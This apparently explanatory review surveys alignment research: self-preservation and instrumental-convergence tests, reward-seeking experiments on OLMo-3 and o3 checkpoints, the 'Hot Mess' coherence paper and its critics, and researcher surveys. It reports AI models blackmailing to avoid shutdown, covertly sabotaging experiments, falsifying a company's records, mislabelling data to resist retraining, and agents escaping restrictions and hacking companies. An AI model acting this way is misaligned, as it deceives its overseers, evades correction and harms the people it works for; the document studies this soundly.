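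It is doubtful that this measures self-preservation. A model may just be playing its assigned part, like a barrister who would score 100% by arguing for every client without caring who wins. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. The results also fit badly with the idea that the tendency grows with intelligence. Models that scored above 85% on a hard science test had rates from 20% to 78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 83%, had a rate of only 3.5%. More reasoning lowered the rate in the models where Migliarini and colleagues varied it, in one case from 70% to 38%. If models were working out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should raise the rate.

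### Following one model through its training

Researchers can better trace where a behaviour came from by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Comparing different finished models can't show this, because they differ in size, data and training all at once. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI published many for its open model OLMo-3.

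After learning to predict text, OLMo-3 went through three stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In RL with verifiable rewards, it earned reward for correct answers to problems that software could check, such as mathematics problems. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer expressed an aim such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or deceiving people.

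| Checkpoint | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RL, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The main advantage of testing several checkpoints is that it shows changes during training that a single test would miss. Researchers who tested only the checkpoint at step 200 would have concluded that RL increases the behaviour, while those who tested only the final model would have concluded that RL reduces it.

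The overall fall is probably real. Between the first row and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing an instrumental answer and 3 started to. If each of those 16 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rise is less certain. At step 200, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers, not much better than chance, compared with 88% for the final model. Most of the rise also happened before this RL began, during preference optimisation. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found that in a sibling of the same model, safety-related values strengthened during supervised fine-tuning and weakened during preference optimisation. The preference data alone largely predicted the changes in values, so the developers' choice of data may explain much of the rise.

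Another, less reassuring explanation for the fall is that OLMo-3 may partly have learned to recognise this sort of question. Models sometimes remark that they seem to be taking a test, and those that do tend to look safer than they are. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) found that such remarks became more common in supervised fine-tuning, nearly vanished in preference optimisation and returned during RL, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the table. But the two studies used different prompts, and nobody has shown that one pattern causes the other. It is also possible that later checkpoints reasoned at greater length and more often reached the answer length limit before describing any plan.

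The results most weaken the claim that optimising a model with RL tends to produce power-seeking whatever the task. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model can earn its reward for a correct proof without needing resources or survival. Defenders of a narrower version can use this explanation to predict that power-seeking will appear when developers reward success at long projects, where money, access and time matter. They might also point out that a larger OLMo-3, with 32 billion parameters, gave more instrumental answers than the smaller one at both stages tested. But its rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

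### How the picture changed in a year

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that, in simulated workplaces, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. This looked like a textbook case of instrumental convergence. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its own models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer failures, and none of the main cases involves a model trying to avoid shutdown.

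In one simulation, a model objected on welfare grounds to an experiment on another AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, though many interfered openly. In a different simulation, a founder was hiding a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records for him in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Another failure was coaching people to disclose confidential information.

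The case closest to Omohundro's list involves stopping people from changing an AI's goals. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, so the right label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that developers would use the opposite label for this purpose, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the expected effect on training must have influenced the labels.

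This is good evidence that some models will act to protect values from training, even if that means being dishonest. But the values were often those of AI models in general, and the judge treated the label as affecting itself in only some of its written reasoning. More precise instructions reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, largely because it then declined to give a label. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts about topics Claude models care about and deliberately searched for failures, so the failure rates they found do not describe ordinary use.

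The variety of the failures is some evidence against a general drive for survival and resources, though someone who believes in one can argue that developers suppressed its best-known symptom and others took its place. Such a drive would not make a model help a stranger falsify his accounts, and the models that sabotaged or mislabelled mostly seemed to be acting on moral objections. A more capable system that overrode its developers for moral reasons could still be dangerous.

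### Is reward what a trained model wants?

The second claim looks almost true by definition. Developers use RL to increase a model's reward, so surely the result is a model that wants reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that this confuses what the training procedure does with what the model learns. The simplest RL algorithms update a model like this:

change in the model = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the action more likely

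Reward enters the training update only as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever inside the model led to the action, and the model need never observe it. Training will strengthen thoughts about reward if they helped produce the action, but if the model was just solving the problem, training will strengthen its problem-solving. Turner concluded that RL could make a model want reward, but that anyone who claims it will has to argue for it. He did not expect reward to become a trained agent's main goal.

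Ajeya Cotra argued for the opposing view in the same year, without relying on a definition. She argued that a model which understands its situation would score well by working out what its evaluators will reward. The essay *Physics of RL* adds that such thinking might spread because it helps with every task, while other skills help only with particular ones. It hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

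Suppose, using invented numbers, that reasoning about the grader starts out a million times less likely than an ordinary approach, a gap of about 20 doublings. Training on each kind of task doubles the odds of that task's specialised approach once. It also gives reasoning about the grader a quarter of a doubling, which carries over to every other task. After ten kinds of task, that reasoning has gained 2.5 doublings and is still negligible. After 100, it has gained 25 and is the more likely approach on every task. The weak point is the assumption that the gain carries over completely. One commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over well, and nobody would call it reward-seeking.

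Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a boat-racing program that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a coding test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Because this model behaves as the developers wanted, watching behaviour is usually not enough to detect reward-seeking.

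### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader. A model that cares about its grader should then behave differently. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each to predict thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose preference carries more weight.

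The two preferences have to change together, because when the team changed only one in early trials, models inferred that if one authority liked something, the others probably did too. The team also tested the method on models it had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority each time.

The researchers then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a job.

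| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The team mostly compares odds because a percentage already near 0 or 100 has little room to move. For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise are 0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7 under one belief and 0.09 / 0.91 ≈ 0.1 under the other, a ratio of about 68. For the early checkpoint, the ratio is about 2.

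The grader's influence on neutral matters of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, also grew over the run, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the balance between them changed little, so the model had not merely become more suggestible. In a separate comparison of two versions of an open OpenAI model, the one that had learned to hack its rewards shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, and the ordinary one by 33.

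This is strong evidence that RL can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants, even against its developers' wishes. It should change the mind of anyone who took Turner's essay to mean there was little to worry about. His account of the mechanism holds up better. Reward-seeking grew during the run instead of being present from the beginning, as one would expect if training has to build it out of thoughts the model already has. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, both checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in around 30% of transcripts, so training had something to strengthen.

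His prediction about what agents ultimately value remains untested. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The distinction matters for more capable systems because a model that likes approval may remain manageable as long as someone is grading it, while one with another aim has no reason to behave once graders can no longer affect it. Such a model would also be an example of instrumental convergence.

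The checkpoints differ from the released o3, which did have safety training, and the measurements cover only coding environments. LessWrong user vigji tried the method on OLMo-3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). RL on checkable answers therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least not at a level this method can detect. OpenAI probably gave o3 far more RL on more varied tasks, which would explain the difference, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints.

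### An equation for how traits spread

Both sides of this dispute are making claims about which habits become more common during training, and biologists have a tool for that kind of question. The Price equation describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. For a model, the population is all the responses it might give. Let *z* be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the factor by which training multiplies that response's weight. Then

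change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to earn more reward than the rest. Suppose 20% of responses reason about the grader and succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time, and training weights responses by their success. The average weight is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.032, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.032 / 0.44, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. Reasoning about the grader spread because it was correlated with success, although nobody rewarded it directly.

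*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose reward ignores the trait completely. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned reward, and less common when the correlation was negative. If no response had the trait to begin with, training did not produce it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar purpose. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they have so far mostly made in words.

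In these terms, Turner and his opponents disagree about two quantities that researchers can estimate: how often a model reasons about its grader before RL, and how much more reward it earns when it does. RL will make the habit spread by selection if both are positive, though perhaps very slowly at first, but not if either is zero.

With the success rates above, each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A trait that starts in one in a million responses needs about 34 rounds to appear in half of them. After 17 rounds it still appears in only about one in a thousand, so someone who tested a checkpoint then would probably find nothing. This is a good reason not to read too much into the OLMo-3 result, but someone could use the same argument to explain away any negative result. To prevent that, researchers would have to estimate the trait's starting frequency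 and the ratio of success rates early in a training run, and publish the frequency they expect at the end.

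## Testing whether capable models fail coherently: the "Hot Mess" paper

Researchers who run experiments on reward-seeking and instrumental convergence are trying to learn which goal a model pursues. They rely on an older assumption that a highly capable AI will pursue some goal consistently. In the best-known illustration, the owner of a paperclip company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments and paves the planet with factories to do it. To succeed, the AI would have to stick to that one goal through a long and difficult plan. If it kept losing track of the goal, it might cause accidents, but it probably wouldn't overthrow governments.

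### A conjecture and a survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, named the assumed property "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or institution. He doubted that intelligence produces it. He called people a "hot mess" because they change their goals and sabotage their own plans, even though they are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth. He conjectured that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently.

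To test this, he recruited 14 scientists who had or were working towards a PhD. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence mostly ranked lower for coherence.

The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. This may be because the coherence question covered several things at once, including whether a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also noted that people may find it hard to follow what a clever creature is doing, so crows could be as coherent as sea anemones and still look more erratic.

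In a LessWrong discussion of the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one user replied that a less coherent agent can still harm a weaker one. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by treating an agent's effective power as roughly its ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of ability that applies half of it coherently has an effective power of 50. One with 1,000 units that applies only 20% coherently has 200, so it is four times as powerful despite being less coherent.

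He also said people should worry if they found evidence that intelligence and coherence had started to rise together. To look for such evidence, researchers needed a measure of coherence that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein had suggested a measure in a footnote, and he later developed it with researchers from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

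error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on the same question, changing the random seed and, for some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They then calculated

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means that its mistakes have almost nothing in common. (The first version of the paper called this quantity just "incoherence".)

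The formula is easiest to follow for programming problems, where software runs a set of tests on the model's code. If the code passes one of these tests in a share *p* of the runs, then

- error = 1 − *p*
- bias² = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so error-incoherence for a single test is the pass rate. A model that passes in nine runs out of ten scores 0.9, and a model that never passes scores 0, whether it was pursuing another aim or didn't know how to write the code.

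### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
- the software problems in SWE-bench Verified;
- questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, both with and without answers to choose from;
- a toy task for which they trained their own small models.

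Their main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025.

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true of every frontier model and every task the researchers measured. Models also got more of these questions wrong, so the extra reasoning and actions were partly a sign of difficulty.

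More mistakes do not automatically raise the ratio, although one commenter thought the finding was trivially true because harder tasks cause more mistakes. If a model's pass rate on a test falls from 90% to 10%, its error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The measured rise means that failures on long tasks were increasingly ones the model would have avoided on another try.

The results for larger models were mixed.

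| Setting | Error-incoherence as models get larger |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Flat or rising, with a lot of noise |
| Gemma 3, four easier groups of MMLU questions | Falls |
| Gemma 3, hardest group | Rises slightly |
| Llama 3, hardest group | Does not rise |
| Toy task | Rises |

In the toy task, models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

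Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that an AI could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers did train it for, so they recommend worrying relatively more about reward hacking.

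### What the ratio hides

Two invented models show why a high score need not mean messier behaviour.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Model B scores more than three times as high as Model A, even though its variance is a fifth lower and its squared bias is 15 times lower. The ratio rises whenever bias falls faster than variance, as happened in the toy task.

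The score can also change while a model's aims stay the same. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. If a developer averaged eight answers from Model B, its variance would fall to 0.01 and its error-incoherence to 0.01 / 0.03, or 0.33. Most of its remaining error would then be consistent. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for an AI acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But developers have good reason to find other ways of correcting errors, and Hägele and colleagues expect those to lower the score too.

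An average also doesn't show which tasks the bias is on. Suppose Model B was tested on 100 tasks, and its squared bias is 1 on two of them and 0 on the rest. The average is still 0.02. If those two tasks are the only ones in which the model could switch off its own monitoring, and it does so every time, that 0.02 matters far more than the larger figure.

Consistent failures of this kind do occur. In Lynch and colleagues' workplace simulations, DeepSeek V4 falsified the company's records every time, so its error-incoherence there would be 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which gives 0.45. An average over exam questions and bug fixes can miss such cases.

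### A technical term and an ordinary word

The most prominent criticism came from the LessWrong user RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM mainly objected that the paper defined incoherence as a ratio and then drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense, where an agent is too muddled to pursue a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would get an incoherence score above 0.999, and RobertM asked why anyone should find that reassuring. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

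A commenter compared the paper to a mistake identified in a 1976 essay. The mistake is to name something in a program after a familiar feature of the human mind, experiment on it, and then announce discoveries about the mental feature. Alex Turner's complaint about the word "reward" is similar, but that misleading name was decades old, whereas readers caught the one in this paper soon after publication.

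One of the paper's authors largely accepted the point about the name, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and said the team had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as whether the errors within a single run are related. This gap is important because an AI that competently pursued a different goal in each run would score as highly incoherent but could still be dangerous.

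Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper but apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily. He thought a model like the one in RobertM's example would put people in a much better position, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent between copies or over time. He has a point, since copies pursuing different goals would find it harder to carry out a plan together. But his argument doesn't show that the rare consistent failures will be harmless.

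They also disagreed about model size. RobertM first wrote that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but after another user, David Johnston, objected, RobertM corrected the post to say that coherence rose or stayed the same in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. Those two are the 2023 survey and the toy task. The third, the only one that tested real language models, had mixed results.

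On deception, RobertM argued that a model secretly waiting for a chance to act against its developers would look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model fits the framework, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. Sohl-Dickstein is right once the model acts. RobertM is right about the period before that, when the model's only errors are honest mistakes and researchers can't use the measure to distinguish it from a model with no hidden aim.

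The paper also makes a theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that it moves from one state to the next, and hardly any possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM quoted Claude Opus 4.5's answer that hardly any of them produce grammatical English either, but training gets models to do it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work hard for every such property. Developers are working hard to make models complete long projects, but he replied that this effort reduces errors in general and does not particularly shift the remaining errors towards bias or variance. If so, the theoretical argument gives little reason to expect either kind of error to dominate.

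The team revised both the paper and the blog post after the criticism. The later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" throughout, though the abstract on the conference page still has the original term. In the blog post, the team replaced a heading that had announced a shift in alignment priorities with a recommendation to worry relatively more about reward hacking. The criticism changed the wording more than the inference, since the revised abstract still concludes that AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

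### Does longer reasoning cause incoherence?

Another LessWrong critic argued that question difficulty might explain the main result, since models reason for longer about harder questions and might also answer them less consistently. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this. For each question, they compared the attempts where a model reasoned for longer than its median with the shorter attempts. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

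The critic thought this control was not enough. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered.

Another of the paper's results supports this doubt. When the researchers deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made models incoherent, the larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps models notice and correct their errors, but did not establish this. The correlation is still useful for describing failures on long tasks, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen as developers train models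 to reason for longer.

A further critic objected that the measure merges three kinds of failure with different causes:

- The model read a crucial warning early on but lost track of it after thousands of words of other work.
- The model never had the information and did not stop to look for it.
- The model had everything it needed and chose badly, because its values were wrong for that situation.

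The critic proposed a way to separate failures caused by lost information from those that reflect the model's values. Researchers could take the recorded failures and repeat the warning just before the decision. If the model then behaved well, it had lost track of the warning. They could also give the model an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would point to the model's values. The critic expected these to be a small minority, and thought lost information explained most of the rise with length.

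This experiment would be valuable because bias and variance don't correspond to these causes. A model that always forgets the same warning will fail consistently and add to the bias, while one with conflicting values may choose differently each time and add to the variance. Developers therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether to improve a model's memory or its values.

### What a test must share with the claim

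The deeper problem is construct validity. Psychologists developed the idea to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. AI researchers often neglect it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that when Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

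Hägele and colleagues did much better than that. They defined their measure exactly, tried other versions of it with similar results, and checked that 30 samples gave stable estimates. But a measure can give repeatable results without measuring what it is meant to measure.

One check on the measure is whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls convergent validity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks, but scored the consistency of each task's outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is again the success rate. For a single task scored as pass or fail, the two measures compare as follows.

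| Success rate | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

An agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 can be almost as incoherent as possible by the first measure, which describes only its failures, and is almost perfectly consistent by the second, which describes all of its behaviour. Both measures are legitimate, but someone who wants to know whether an AI could carry out a long plan needs the second. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This supports Sohl-Dickstein's general doubt better than the ratio does, though it shows reliability improving slowly, not getting worse. Rabanser and colleagues also left safety violations out of their overall score, reasoning that an average would hide a rare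 catastrophe.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured whether a model's preferences fit a utility function, which is closer to what the early writers had in mind. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Larger models broke this rule less often, and the largest did so less than 1% of the time. By this measure, coherence rises with scale, which is the warning sign Sohl-Dickstein had described. However, this measure also has a gap, because a model can state consistent preferences in a questionnaire without acting on them over a long project.

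A valid test also has to cover the situation the claim describes, which is an AI that already has a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, because bias can only be defined relative to a target, and they believed that training had not given the models a seriously mistaken objective for these tasks. Most of the errors were therefore failed attempts at the right goal. Such errors can be expected to scatter, and their scatter is little evidence of how a model with a wrong goal would behave.

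Sohl-Dickstein replies to such objections that trends measured in small systems have often predicted the behaviour of much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a good reason to measure trends, but researchers have to measure the quantity in dispute and find a clear trend with size. Johnston, who defended the paper's relevance, argued that a competent AI with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so scattered failures count against that picture. Even he thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

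In a closer test, researchers would train models of several sizes to have the same unwanted goal, then give them long tasks in which that goal conflicted with their instructions. They would measure what share of the models' departures from the instructions served the goal. If that share fell as the models became more capable, it would be strong evidence against the older framing. The framing's defenders would also have to accept the test beforehand. One of them wrote in the discussion that coherence comes with the ability to plan and adapt, and that how or when it appears in current models was not a crux for anything they believed. Someone who holds that view has no reason to change it because of results from current models, however valid the measure.

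## What has moved researchers' opinions

Many researchers have changed their minds about AI, some more than once since 2023. Surveys can track the opinions of large groups, but they show little about why those opinions change. Few researchers explain their reasons publicly, and those who do may be wrong about what persuaded them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it polled researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It had not published the 2024 results by October 2025. The questions have stayed almost identical, according to its *FAQ* on methods. The table includes results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

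| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which AI has a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date moved by one year between the first and second surveys and by 13 years between the second and third. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that second interval, which probably explains much of the change. The median estimate of the danger stayed at 5%, so researchers seem to have changed their minds about how fast AI will progress but not about how risky it is. This is not quite certain, because 5% is a popular round number, and the median can stay there even if many people change their estimates.

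Survey answers are comparable only when the question is the same. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. A machine that is better at every task should also be better at every job, but the change in wording moved the date by 69 years, more than any change between surveys.

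The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 reached largely different groups of people. The first two drew their samples from two conferences, and the third added four more publication venues. The larger group gave similar answers about extinction, but the surveys can't show whether any particular person changed their mind.

Critics have mostly worried about who responds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought they presupposed that AI threatens humanity's existence. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts estimated that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had similar motives, or about 8.5% of everyone it contacted. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents,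 the share of researchers giving at least 5% would fall from about half to 46%. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts did not account for the result.

Alignment researchers have no comparable series. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (38%). Their median estimates of existential risk were 20% from too little technical safety research and 30% from AI that does not do what its operators intended. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* found these estimates notably higher than other published ones, but warned that most of those define the risk differently and are not directly comparable.

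A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Those three surveys covered different subjects, so they will be most useful when the institute repeats their questions.

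More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone can come to favour this policy because AI is arriving sooner, even if their estimate of the danger has not changed.

### The belief that alignment must succeed on the first try

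For most of the 2010s, many people working on AI thought that humanity might have to solve alignment on the first attempt or die. This belief assumes that some AI will eventually be powerful enough for a mistake to be irreversible, and that what researchers learn from weaker systems will not carry over to it. Transformer reported that the belief was waning by early 2026.

Garriga-Alonso rejects the first claim. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. He reasons that new models need enormous capital, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been "extremely smooth". These observations about the industry count against an earlier expectation of sudden jumps, and they don't depend on whether current models behave well.

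Jan Leike mainly disputes the second claim. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls getting nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of RL were cheating on coding tests, lying and blackmailing people in simulations. He wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic, which he says "didn't age well". His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time.

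Leike's most important lesson was that "simple interventions are very effective at steering the model towards more aligned behavior". For example, after Anthropic added some training data aimed at blackmail and similar conduct, the measured rate fell to roughly zero. He expects AI to become a human-level alignment researcher through many small improvements, so "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". People could still read and understand that researcher's work, and the AI could then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

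He concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge. A reader raised another concern about the plan, that thousands of copies of one model may share the same subtle mistake, whereas human scientists catch one another's errors because they make different ones. If so, researchers would learn less from repeated attempts than the number of attempts suggests.

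Hubinger (evhub) works at the same company and likes the same models, but he thinks researchers "haven't received much evidence" against alignment being extremely hard. He says they have so far met only easy versions of the problems. They can still read what a model does and tell whether it is wrong, and the badly behaved models they have found mostly stated their intentions openly. He expects later models to hide theirs better.

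At the beginning of 2024, he had given probabilities for three ways in which training might produce catastrophic misalignment:

- learning to predict text, at sufficient scale, creates a misaligned model by itself (5–10%);
- RL accidentally brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text (10–15%);
- RL on long projects in the real world creates an agent that seeks power (20–25%).

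By November 2025 he had cut his first estimate to 1–5%, because much larger models had remained predictors, as he and his co-authors had argued in 2023 they would. At the midpoints of his ranges, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.6. But if the three dangers are independent and his other two estimates did not change, the chance of at least one fell only from 37% to 34%. Even a clear success on the first danger barely affected his overall view, because he had never thought most of the danger lay there.

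Hubinger also keeps a milder version of the first-try belief. He thinks that once people can no longer judge a model's behaviour, developers will need a training method they trust to work without being able to check the result. He calls this "one-shotting alignment". Unlike the older pessimists, he expects researchers to be able to rehearse it on models they have deliberately made misaligned.

Yudkowsky still doubts that there will be enough time to learn from mistakes. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), he and others at MIRI argue that AI will not stop at human ability. They point out that within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. If research on AI goes the same way, Leike's readable, human-level AI researcher will exist only briefly. This is a good reason not to count on a long transition, though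 Go is a narrow game with an exact score, and AI's progress in research has so far taken years. The argument is about AI above human level, so good audit results from 2025 do little to weaken it.

### Opinions after the incidents of 2026

Some opinions soon moved the other way. In May 2026 AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their restrictions and reaching the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount these events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, while considering how the book had aged. People who had relied mainly on argument could now also cite model behaviour.

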